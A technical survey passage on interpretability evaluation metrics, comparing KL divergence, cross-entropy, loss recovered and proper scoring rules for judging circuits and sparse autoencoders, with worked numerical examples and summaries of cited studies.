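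Real interventions can be this uneven. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, changed the final hidden state of ten open-weight models as they read 1,024 web documents. The target was the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. Xu replaced the state's component in those directions with its average and compared the result with random changes of the same length. In every model, the mean KL and the mean rise in loss were several times as large as for the random changes. Yet for a typical document, the targeted change was about as harmful as a random one. It produced the larger KL in only 47 to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss.

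Lee and Heimersheim (2024) also use mean KL in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, and warn that it may oversimplify. The pattern in their averages was less clear when they looked at individual positions. Reporting a median and a high percentile alongside the mean would take almost no extra computation.

Per-token averages also need care when measuring effects on text the model generates. The KL between two distributions over whole sequences is the sum of the expected per-token KLs, by the chain rule for KL, which *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses to compare fine-tuned models with their originals. An average of 0.05 nats per token therefore adds up to 5 nats over 100 tokens. But the expectation is over preceding text generated from P, and corpus text is written by people, so multiplying a corpus average by passage length gives at best a rough estimate of the sequence KL.

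### Small interventions have quadratically small KL

Let d be the list of changes that an intervention makes to the logits. From the softmax,

log qᵢ = log pᵢ + dᵢ − log Σⱼ pⱼ exp(dⱼ)

and substituting this into the definition of KL gives an exact formula:

KL(P‖Q) = log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(dᵢ) − Σᵢ pᵢdᵢ

*IO-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing models, expands KL around the clean logits. At that point KL is zero. Its gradient with respect to the intervened logits is Q − P, which is also zero there because Q equals P. The first term that survives is the second-order one, whose matrix of second derivatives is diag(P) − PPᵀ. So for small d,

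KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ dᵀ(diag(P) − PPᵀ)d

The expression dᵀ(diag(P) − PPᵀ)d is the variance of the logit changes, weighting each token by its clean probability. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a variance of zero, as it should, because the output probabilities don't change.

For example, take P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and raise the first token's logit by 0.1. The variance is 0.1² × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0021, so the formula gives 0.00105 nats, and the exact value is 0.00104. Doubling the change to 0.2 roughly quadruples the KL, to 0.0041. At a change of 2, the formula gives 0.42 nats and the exact value is 0.30, so the approximation is no longer accurate.

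Xu rewrites the variance as a sum over pairs of tokens, with each pair's squared change in logit difference weighted by the product of the two tokens' probabilities. In this sense, KL is a weighted combination of every possible logit difference. If a model splits its probability evenly between "cup" and "glass", raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives a KL of about ε²/2, whereas the same change to two very unlikely words gives a KL near zero.

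Cross-entropy behaves differently. Averaged over the text distribution R, its change for small d is approximately

Σᵢ (pᵢ − rᵢ)dᵢ + ½ Var_P(d)

where Var_P(d) is the variance from the KL formula. The extra term is linear in d and has a sign. It is zero for every possible d only if the clean model already matches the text distribution. Halving a small intervention therefore tends to halve its effect on cross-entropy, while its KL falls to a quarter.

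KL is a poor measure for adding up contributions. If two heads each produce a KL of 0.001 nats and push the logits in the same direction, their combined KL is about 0.004 nats. If they push in opposite directions, it is about zero. Their contributions to logit difference roughly add up in both cases.

The quadratic start also affects how to read plots of KL against perturbation size. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations in the middle of GPT-2 small along various directions and found that KL typically stayed on a plateau before rising roughly linearly. Any smooth model will show some flatness at the start, because KL is at its minimum at zero perturbation. A plateau is informative about the network only if it is longer than the quadratic formula predicts.

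### Why ACDC uses KL

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes ACDC, an algorithm that searches for a circuit by deleting connections from a model. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from the corrupted prompt and recomputes the KL between the full model and what remains. If the KL has risen by less than a chosen threshold, the connection stays deleted.

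One attraction of KL is that it needs no labels. The same code can run on indirect objects, dates or program documentation without anybody choosing a right and a wrong token. (For two toy models whose outputs aren't next-token predictions, the researchers used a squared distance.)

KL also has a minimum of zero, which the full model reaches, whereas a circuit's logit difference can be larger or smaller than the full model's. In one trial where an early version of ACDC maximised logit difference on the IOI task, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Matching the model's logit difference instead doesn't solve the problem. Whether ACDC keeps a component then depends on whether the circuit's logit difference is currently above or below the model's, and therefore on the order in which ACDC tests the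 connections.

Conmy and colleagues concluded that KL was the "least flawed" of the metrics they tried. It worked fairly well on all their tasks except completing Python documentation, and using it on IOI produced a circuit whose heads were all in the circuit found by hand. They cautioned that results varied too much between tasks to support a general rule.

Even with KL, ACDC recovered the negative heads only when the threshold was very small. A likely reason is that deletions can compensate for each other. Once the search has deleted a head that promotes "Mary", deleting one that suppresses "Mary" can bring Q closer to P again. KL measures only the deviation of the whole circuit, so errors that cancel do not increase it.

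### Gradient estimates that return zero

Testing 32,000 connections with separate runs is slow, and larger models have many more. Attribution patching replaces the runs with a linear estimate:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the metric

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compute this estimate for every connection at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. They point out that the method can't work with KL. They take the gradient on the clean run, where KL is at its minimum, so the estimate would be exactly zero for every connection, however important. They use task-specific metrics instead.

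The problem arises because the run that supplies the gradient is also the reference. In a denoising experiment, the gradient can come from the corrupted run while P remains the clean prompt's prediction. KL then starts above zero and generally has a usable gradient. Cross-entropy on an observed token y has a nonzero gradient even on the clean run, because its derivative with respect to y's logit is p(y) − 1.

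Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, solve the zero-gradient problem with integrated gradients. They blend the clean and corrupted prompts' token embeddings in several proportions, compute the gradient at each blend and average the results. Q differs from P at most of these blends, so the gradient there is not zero. They found that five blends were enough, so the method needs much less compute than real patching.

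Suppose KL grows exactly quadratically along the path from the clean to the corrupted input, and one of the m evaluation points is the clean input, as in their formula. The estimate is then (m − 1)/m of the true effect, which is zero with one step and 80% with five. With two or more steps, the ranking of connections would not change, because every connection would be underestimated by the same factor.

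KL attributions can depend on the number of steps taken along the path. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses KL to find which parts of a fine-tuned adapter matter and repeats its analysis with different numbers of steps. The main result, a difference in how similar two sets of attributions are, was 0.06 with one step (with a confidence interval that included zero), 0.10 with three, 0.31 with four and 0.26 with seven. Anyone using KL this way should check that the result has stopped changing as steps are added.

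Another option is to compute the quadratic term itself. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) does so for an intervention that adds a small vector αv to a hidden state. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to that state, the logits change by about αJv, and

KL(P‖Q) ≈ (α²/2) vᵀJᵀ(diag(P) − PPᵀ)Jv

Second derivatives of a deep network normally take a lot of computation, but this formula needs only first derivatives. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains why the second-order term is still exact: every term containing the network's second derivatives is multiplied by the gradient of KL, which is zero at the clean run. This zero gradient is also why attribution patching fails here. The formula is still a local approximation, and replacing a head's whole output may be too large a change for it to be accurate.

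### How the two measures are related

Averaged over the text distribution R, the change in cross-entropy is Σᵢ rᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). Adding and subtracting Σᵢ rᵢ log rᵢ gives

expected change in cross-entropy = KL(R‖Q) − KL(R‖P)

This is how far the intervened predictions are from the text distribution R, minus how far the clean predictions were from it. We can't measure either term separately on natural text, because we don't know R, but we can estimate the difference from a sample of tokens.

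If the clean model were perfect, P would equal R and KL(R‖P) would be zero. The expected change in cross-entropy would then equal KL(P‖Q), which is never negative, so no intervention could improve the cross-entropy on average. Real models aren't perfect, so an intervention with a positive KL(P‖Q) can still improve the expected cross-entropy.

Suppose the clean model predicts three tokens A, B and C with probabilities P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but their true frequencies are R = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The clean model is overconfident, and an intervention corrects it exactly, so the predictions after the intervention are Q = R.

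| Token | P | Q and R | log(P/Q) | Weighted by P | Weighted by R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3365 | 0.2355 | 0.1682 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4055 | −0.0811 | −0.1216 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.6931 | −0.0693 | −0.1386 |
| Sum | | | | 0.085 | −0.092 |

The KL divergence is 0.085 nats, about the size of the damage from splicing an SAE into GPT-2, but the cross-entropy has improved by 0.092 nats. The intervention has failed if it was meant to reproduce the model's computation, because the model is overconfident and the intervened version isn't. If it was meant to test whether a component helps the model predict text, the answer is that the component made the predictions worse.

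The opposite disagreement occurs when the true token keeps its probability and the others change. Suppose a story continues "John gave the bag to the cashier". After "to", the clean run gives "the" a probability of 0.3, "Mary" 0.6 and "John" 0.1, and the intervened run gives "the" 0.3, "Mary" 0.1 and "John" 0.6. The cross-entropy doesn't change, but KL is 0.90 nats because the intervention moved probability from "Mary" to "John", who is the wrong recipient because he is the one giving the bag.

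Measuring the loss on more text may not reveal the swap. The loss rises by 1.79 nats where the next word is "Mary" and falls by 1.79 nats where it is "John". If the two names are equally common in this context, the average change is zero however much text is used.

The difference between the measures is informative in its own right. Subtracting KL(P‖Q) from the expected change in cross-entropy leaves

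Σᵢ (rᵢ − pᵢ) log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

A negative value means the intervention tended to take probability from tokens that the clean model overrated, or to give it to tokens that the clean model underrated. In the overconfident example, the value is −0.177 nats. A researcher who has already computed both averages on the same text needs no further measurements to get this figure.

Measuring the change in cross-entropy also takes more text than measuring KL. KL uses every probability at a position, so it is exact for that context. The change in cross-entropy depends on which token occurred. In the three-token example, it would be 0.34, −0.41 or −0.69 nats at any one position. *Right Reset* (2026) uses both measures to find topic boundaries, by deleting earlier text and measuring how much the predictions change. It notes that the log ratio on observed tokens would average to KL if the tokens were sampled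 from the model's full-context predictions. Tokens from a corpus are sampled from R, so the log ratio is a biased estimate of KL however large the corpus is.

### SAE errors and random errors

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee used both measures to test whether SAEs make unusually harmful errors. Gurnee ran GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens, in sequences of 128, and replaced residual stream activations with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random vector equally far from the original activation. If SAE errors were like random noise, the two replacements would do about the same damage.

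Depending on the layer, the reconstructions produced a KL 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as random vectors did, and increased the loss 2 to 4 times as much. The KL gap persisted when Gurnee intervened on only one token, so errors accumulating over a sequence don't fully explain it. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7.

Both measures led to the same conclusion here, and the identity suggests why. GPT-2 small's predictions are imperfect, but there is no particular reason to expect an SAE's errors to correct them, so an output distribution that moves away from P usually moves away from R as well.

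Gurnee nevertheless argued that KL is in principle the better test of an SAE, because a faithful reconstruction should preserve every token's probability and loss depends only on the correct token's. A commenter doubted that SAEs need to be so faithful. In the commenter's view, if the original model gives the correct token a much higher probability than the SAE run does, the model is probably doing something worth explaining, but differences on other tokens might be noise that an explanation could ignore. The commenter allowed that a confident wrong prediction might also deserve an explanation, and that a measure based only on the correct token could miss such a prediction.

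Gurnee agreed that this concern was fair but considered KL a reasonable compromise, because it mostly ignores tokens to which the original model assigned low probability. A distance between log probabilities would count all of them. Gurnee added that the concern was a reason to have good baselines, which would show how much KL to expect from noise.

The reply addresses only part of the objection. Low weights protect against noise among improbable tokens. But an intervention can also shift probability between two plausible continuations unrelated to the behaviour under study, and KL counts that shift in full.

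The result depended heavily on the choice of random baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while Gurnee's random vectors were equally likely to point in any direction. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the experiment with a more realistic baseline. They generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and used the difference between the two as the direction of the error. They confirmed that SAE reconstructions do more damage than Gurnee's random vectors, but most of the gap disappeared against the new baseline. In layer 6 the SAE and baseline KLs were nearly equal, though results in other layers varied considerably. Gurnee's measurements are therefore weak evidence that SAE errors are abnormal. Switching from KL to cross-entropy would not have revealed this, because both measures had the same baseline.

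### Restricting KL to the tokens of interest

One way to meet the commenter's objection is to compute KL within a chosen group of tokens. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) does this in a study of how models close brackets. At each position where a closing bracket is due, it records KL and cross-entropy over the full vocabulary, then rescales the probabilities of four closing-bracket tokens to sum to 1 and computes both measures again. The restricted versions show whether the model still picks the right bracket, regardless of changes in the rest of its prediction.

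Full KL divides exactly into three parts: a KL for the total probability of the group against everything else, a KL within the group, and a KL within the rest. The last two are weighted by the clean probability of the group and of the rest, respectively. In the earlier IOI example, where removing a head lowered both names' logits by 2, full KL is 0.44 nats. All of it comes from probability moving from the names to other words, and the KL within the pair of names is zero. Like logit difference, the restricted measure ignores components that only predict that some name comes next, but it can handle any number of answers.

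KL was attractive for ACDC because it needs no labels. Restricted KL loses this advantage because someone must choose the group. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend KL for comparing the model's full output rather than its performance on one task, and restricted KL measures something between the two.

### Studies that report both measures

Evaluations of SAEs now often include both KL divergence and cross-entropy, partly because SAEBench does. SAEBench rescales them so that zeroing the activation scores 0 and perfect preservation scores 1. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports both scores but considers them insufficient for judging an SAE.

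In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) added KL to the usual squared-error objective for the last 25 million tokens of training SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The increase in cross-entropy from substituting the SAE fell by 20 to 50%. The KL term doesn't use the actual next token, so this is good evidence that for ordinary SAE errors, staying close to P also means staying close to R.

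Better KL and cross-entropy scores did not reliably come with better features. In SAEs with ReLU activations, the extra training improved results on tests of whether single features match known concepts, but worsened them on a test of removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution by comparing ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the network stays frozen at random values. Freezing the encoder or decoder made KL and cross-entropy only modestly worse. When the decoder could move slightly from its random starting point, the results were close to those of fully trained SAEs and sometimes better. Both metrics measure how much of the prediction survives a substitution, but not whether the features are meaningful.

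*ScopeSAE* (2026) holds a single feature at a fixed value and reports three metrics: the ratio of perplexities, which is the exponential of the change in cross-entropy; the change in entropy, which measures how spread out the prediction is; and the share of positions where the top token stays the same. Together, they detect some changes that cross-entropy alone misses. When "Mary" and "John" exchanged probabilities in the story about the cashier, neither the perplexity at that position nor the entropy changed, but the top token did. If the names had exchanged probabilities while "the" stayed on top, none of the three metrics would have changed, and only KL would have shown the swap.

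The measures' results differ most when researchers use them to train an intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examines distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in a model's activations. Replacing the activation's component along that direction with the component from another prompt should change the answer as swapping the underlying concept would. The paper compares the effect of the learned intervention with a reference effect, T. When the training loss was cross-entropy on the desired answer, the effect exceeded T in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where the paper's margin left room for it to do so. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. When the loss was a divergence or a squared error, with everything else unchanged, the effect stayed close to T.

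This happens because cross-entropy on a chosen answer keeps falling until that answer has a probability of 1, so training favours directions that push as hard as possible. A divergence from a target distribution is smallest when the output under the intervention matches the target, and pushing further increases it. The overshoot also appeared on the IOI task, in all 13 cases with two names. A direction trained with cross-entropy can therefore make a concept look two or three times as influential as it is.

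## Fraction recovered: how the baseline sets the score

KL divergence and the rise in cross-entropy are both in nats, and it's hard to know whether a rise of 0.1 nats is a lot. Researchers therefore often rescale the result so that a deliberately damaged model gets 0 and the clean model gets 1. For SAEs the usual version is loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_clean)

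L_clean is the model's average cross-entropy in the clean run, L_SAE is the average when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_ablated is the average when the activation is set to zero.

Suppose the clean loss is 2, the loss with the SAE is 3, and zeroing the activation raises the loss to 13. The SAE recovers (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%. Replacing the activation with its average instead of zeros does less damage, raising the loss only to 7. The score then drops to (7 − 3)/(7 − 2), or 80%, even though the SAE and its effect on the model are the same.

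### What the baseline changes

If two SAEs replace the same activation in the same model on the same text, the choice of baseline can't change which one scores higher, as long as the baseline is worse than the clean model. The score then falls linearly as the SAE's loss rises. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) mostly used the score for such comparisons, between ordinary SAEs and their Gated SAEs, which compute separately which features are active and how strong they are.

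A severe baseline makes different SAEs look alike. With a zero-ablation loss of 13 and a clean loss of 2, SAEs with losses of 2.1 and 2.2 score 99.1% and 98.2%, although the second increases the loss by twice as much. Their shortfalls from 100%, 0.9 and 1.8 points, show this twofold difference whatever the baseline.

Scores are harder to compare between different parts of a model. Zeroing the residual stream at every position leaves the later layers with no information about the text, so the loss rises sharply. Zeroing one attention layer's output may barely change the loss. Suppose the first raises the loss by 11 nats and the second by 0.05. An SAE that adds 0.1 nats at the residual stream scores 99%, while one that adds 0.01 nats at the attention layer scores 80%. The second SAE adds a tenth as much loss but scores lower, because that loss is a fifth of what zeroing its layer would add.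 The two scores therefore don't show which SAE harms the model's predictions more.

Mean ablation is a less extreme baseline, but it requires choosing which text to average over. Researchers still use zero ablation partly because it avoids that choice and keeps scores comparable with earlier papers. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) uses it and interprets a higher score as a sign that the SAE has captured the features that matter most to the model's predictions. That interpretation is generous for a residual-stream baseline, because almost any reconstruction that keeps some information about the text will score well.

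### Scores above 1 and below 0

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) describes its rescaled cross-entropy score as ranging from 0 to 1, but the score exceeds 1 whenever the SAE lowers the loss below that of the clean model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found scores above 1 at an attention layer in Gemma-7B. They used text that differed from Gemma's training data, and at this layer even replacing the activation with its average reduced the loss. A score above 1 there reflects the model's fit to the text more than the quality of the SAE.

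The score is negative if the SAE does more damage than the baseline. It can also be negative if ablation improves the loss, because the denominator then changes sign and a higher score means a higher loss. With a clean loss of 2.00 and an ablated loss of 1.98, an SAE that worsens the loss to 2.01 scores 150%, and one that improves it to 1.97 scores −50%.

The order of averaging also matters when denominators are small. Suppose ablation adds 10 nats of loss on one passage and 0.1 on another of equal length, while the SAE adds 0.5 and 0.2. Averaging the losses first, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues do, gives a score of 93%. Scoring each passage separately gives 95% and −100%, for an average of −2.5%.

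### Rescaled KL for circuits

Circuit researchers rescale KL in much the same way. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trains an agent by reinforcement learning to delete connections from GPT-2 small until only a circuit remains. The faithfulness score is

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL compares the full model's predictions with the circuit's at the position of the answer, and KL_cut is the divergence when activations from the corrupted prompt replace every connection. An empty circuit scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Because KL is never negative, f can't exceed 1. It falls below 0 if the circuit's predictions are further from the clean ones than an empty circuit's are, which could happen if the circuit keeps the heads that suppress the right answer and loses the ones that promote it.

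A rescaled logit difference, unlike rescaled KL, can exceed 1. If 0 means no preference between the names and 1 means the logit difference of 3.55 from the IOI circuit found by hand, the ACDC circuit that reached 5.0 scores 1.41. Rescaled KL counts the excess as error, which lowers the score.

The baseline for f is the corrupted prompt. In the earlier IOI example, the clean run gives "Mary" a probability of 0.49 and "John" 0.014. If the corrupted prompt swaps these probabilities, KL_cut is 1.69 nats. If it uses a third name for the giver, so that "Mary" and "John" are equally likely and their total probability is unchanged, KL_cut is only 0.29 nats. A circuit with a KL of 0.1 nats scores 0.94 with the first baseline and 0.65 with the second. In a real experiment, the circuit's own KL would also change, because the activations outside the circuit come from the corrupted prompt.

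The same value of f can also be easy to reach on one task and impossible on another. Khadka's agent chooses from the 3,000 connections that look most important, out of about 32,000. Keeping all 3,000 gives an f of 0.93 to 0.99 on versions of the IOI task but only 0.85 to 0.92 on versions of the Python documentation task. Khadka therefore sets each task's target slightly below the f that its 3,000 connections give.

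### Converting loss into compute

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) proposed a different way to make the loss interpretable. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the zero-ablation score. They considered this figure uninformative because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a very poor explanation of the model's behaviour can score highly.

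"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" estimates how much pretraining compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE in place. The estimate is 10% of the compute used for GPT-4, even though the same SAE scores 98.2% on loss recovered.

The conversion needs a scaling curve, which gives the loss that a model reaches for each amount of training compute. The researcher finds the compute at which the curve passes through the SAE run's loss and divides it by the compute at which it passes through the clean loss. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* gives a version of the curve from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of language-model training:

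L(c) = 1.69 + 514.5/10^(0.156c) + 560.2/10^(0.1512c)

where c is the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations. On this curve, a loss of 2 takes about 10^23.1 operations and a loss of 3 takes about 10^19.0. The SAE in the worked example, with its score of 91%, therefore leaves a model equivalent to one trained with about 1/12,000 of the compute. Other model families and datasets have different curves, so this number is only an illustration, but any curve that flattens toward a floor will behave similarly.

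This helps reconcile the two GPT-4 figures. If zeroing the activation added 10 nats, the missing 1.8% would be 0.18 nats. A tenfold cut in compute from a loss of 2 adds only 0.13 nats on the Chinchilla curve.

### Do linear scales flatter SAEs?

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has argued that reporting loss on a linear scale makes SAEs look much better than they are. In Bushnaq's example, going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because each improvement takes more compute as the loss falls. The Chinchilla curve never gets as low as 1.5, but on that curve, going from 2.0 to 2.5 cuts the equivalent compute by a factor of about 530, compared with about 3 for going from 4.5 to 5.0.

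Bushnaq's explanation is that a small part of a model may be enough for most common predictions. An SAE that captured only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might then raise the loss by only a fraction of a nat. KL has the same weakness, because a given KL probably means more missing internal structure in a strong model than in a weak one. Bushnaq considered loss recovered worse than the raw loss, because readers can't interpret it without the clean loss and the baseline, which papers don't always report.

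The GPT-4 SAE had the best result Bushnaq knew of when converted to compute. Bushnaq guessed that most other SAEs would leave a model worth 1% to 10% of the original compute, or less, though most papers' scores were difficult to convert. Studying circuits would probably lower the figure further, because it requires SAEs at several layers at once.

Other researchers agreed that the zero-ablation baseline produces misleadingly high scores, but they had reservations about the alternative because fitting a scaling curve accurately is difficult and requires smaller models comparable to the one under study. One researcher therefore preferred to report the plain rise in loss. This researcher also thought that an SAE could be useful despite a large loss of equivalent compute, and that its performance on downstream tasks was the better test.

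These replies don't refute Bushnaq's main point. An SAE could be useful for one task, such as removing a bias from a classifier, even if its reconstruction is poor and misses most of what the model knows. But equivalent compute is also a limited measure, because two models with equal loss needn't have the same abilities. A large model with an SAE might keep its grammar and lose rare facts, while a small model might be somewhat worse at everything. Another suggestion in the discussion was to run the damaged model on ordinary question-answering benchmarks to see which subjects it does worse on.

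### Splice costs in nine models

In November 2026, Delisle and Tan published the plain rise in cross-entropy from inserting an SAE into the middle layer of each of nine models. The SAEs all share one design. The table below gives their results for the standard SAEs. The last column, added for illustration, shows the loss recovered if ablation raised the loss to 10.8 nats, the loss from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens.

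| Model | Clean loss | Rise with SAE | Loss recovered from a baseline of 10.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 98.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 97.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 97.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 98.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 98.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 98.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 98.9% |
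| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 99.0% |

The raw increases in loss differ by a factor of three, but the rescaled scores all lie between 97% and 99%. Even the raw increases need some care when compared between model families, because the losses are per token and each family splits text into tokens differently.

The four Pythia models share a tokenizer, so their losses can be roughly converted to compute without fitting a curve. With its SAE, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.205, slightly worse than the clean loss of Pythia-1.4B. Pythia models all train on about the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. Pythia-6.9B with its SAE is therefore equivalent to a model trained with no more than about a fifth of its compute. For Pythia-1.4B with its SAE, a straight line between the clean losses of Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-160M, on a logarithmic scale of model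 size, gives an equivalent size of about 1 billion parameters, or three-quarters of the original. The larger model's SAE adds about twice as many nats of loss as the smaller model's, but the equivalent reduction in compute is much more than twice as large.

The clean losses also show how lenient the rescaled score is. Replacing Pythia-6.9B with Pythia-160M, which has about a fortieth of the parameters, would recover 87% of the loss from the same baseline of 10.8 nats.

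Delisle and Tan found a similar problem with variance explained, another common score for SAEs. Variance explained compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction, which the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. Training SAEs without that one direction and restoring it afterwards nearly halved the rise in loss but increased variance explained by only about 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%.

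### Fidelity scores and downstream tasks

SAEBench tested whether SAEs that reconstruct well are also useful downstream, using more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that good fidelity at a given sparsity is "necessary but not sufficient" for downstream usefulness. When fewer than 100 features were active at once, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality, ranked fifth of the seven types on fidelity but performed best on five of the benchmark's eight metrics.

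One of those five metrics measures absorption, in which a feature for a general concept fails to fire on some examples because more specific features fire instead. A feature for words that start with S might fire on 95% of them and miss the rest for no obvious reason. SAEs trained with p-annealing consistently did better than Gated SAEs on this metric but recovered less of the loss. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered but made absorption worse.

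Fidelity was still somewhat informative. ReLU SAEs, the original type, had the worst loss recovered and did worse than the other types on most downstream tests. The score seems more useful for identifying a weak design than for choosing among good ones, and most types had similar fidelity with between 100 and 500 active features.

Some of the downstream tests are unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of SAEBench's evaluations and advised against using two of them, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Both delete selected features and measure the effect on simple classifiers. When 500 features were deleted, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as though training made the SAEs worse. At the standard setting of ten, the spurious correlation removal score still fell for two of the four SAEs. These two tests are among the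 five on which Matryoshka SAEs did best, so that part of the SAEBench result is now doubtful. The audit didn't cover absorption.

Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, with three random seeds each, and checked which metrics could distinguish differences between variants from chance differences between training runs. Only seven of 34 could, and four of those measured reconstruction. This repeatability makes reconstruction attractive as a benchmark, but it doesn't show that reconstruction is the right thing to measure.

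In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, so they could check directly whether each SAE had found them. One type, the Matching Pursuit SAE, achieved better reconstruction by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the true ones. Noise in downstream tests can't explain this, because the comparison uses the true features themselves.

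## Proper scoring rules and which common measures satisfy them

A language model forecasts the next token at every position in a text, much as a weather forecaster predicts rain. In 1950, Glenn Brier looked for a way to grade weather forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the theory that grew out of this work. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who reports the true probabilities gets the best score on average. Cross-entropy meets this condition, but several popular interpretability measures do not.

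### Honest reports and expected scores

Suppose the possible outcomes have true probabilities r₁, r₂, … and a forecaster reports f₁, f₂, … . Let S(f, i) be the penalty when outcome i occurs. The expected penalty is

S(f, r) = Σᵢ rᵢ S(f, i)

The score is proper if S(r, r) ≤ S(f, r) for every r and f, so no report does better on average than the truth. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses rewards instead of penalties, which reverses the inequality.

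The two best-known strictly proper scores are

log score = −log f_y

Brier score = Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where y is the outcome that occurred, and oᵢ is 1 for that outcome and 0 for all others. Averaged over text, the log score is cross-entropy. For yes-or-no events, many papers use a binary Brier score that includes only the probability of "yes". As *RCProb* (2026) points out, this is half the full version.

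A short calculation shows why the log and Brier scores are strictly proper when there are two outcomes. If an event has true probability r and the forecaster reports p, the expected log penalty is −r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is (p − r)/(p(1 − p)). The derivative of the expected binary Brier penalty is 2(p − r). Both derivatives are negative when p is below r and positive when p is above r, so each expected penalty has its only minimum at p = r.

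Propriety matters even though a language model has no private opinion to misreport. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, considers it obvious that scores apply equally to forecasts from people and machines. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* argues that only proper scores evaluate forecasts consistently, whether or not anyone is trying to influence the forecaster. Under an improper score, a model with the right probabilities can score worse than a model with the wrong ones, however much text the researcher uses, so an intervention that makes the predictions worse can look like an improvement.

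### Probability, logit difference and accuracy

The probability assigned to the correct answer is an improper scoring rule. A forecaster who believes that rain has a probability of 0.7 and reports 0.7 will score 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Reporting 1 gives an expected score of 0.70. In general, reporting p gives an expected score of 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1.

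The same thing happens with tokens. Suppose the next word in some context is "Mary" half the time, "the" 30% of the time and "her" 20% of the time. A model with exactly these probabilities gives the observed word an average probability of 0.38. An intervention that makes the model certain of "Mary" raises the average to 0.50, even though it makes the cross-entropy infinite. The probability difference that Geng and colleagues use as an additional circuit score has the same flaw, because with two answers it equals 2p − 1, a rescaling of the probability p.

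No reported probability maximises the expected logit difference, because favouring the likelier answer more strongly always raises it. Logit difference equals the wrong answer's log penalty minus the right answer's, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) notes. Each penalty is strictly proper alone, but their difference isn't. Suppose the first of two possible answers is correct 70% of the time, and the model favours it by d logits. The logit difference is d when the first answer is correct and −d when the second is, so the average is 0.7d − 0.3d = 0.4d. Reporting the true probabilities means d = 0.85, which gives an average of 0.34 and a cross-entropy of 0.61 nats. Raising d to 10 increases the average to 4, but it also increases cross-entropy to 3.0 nats.

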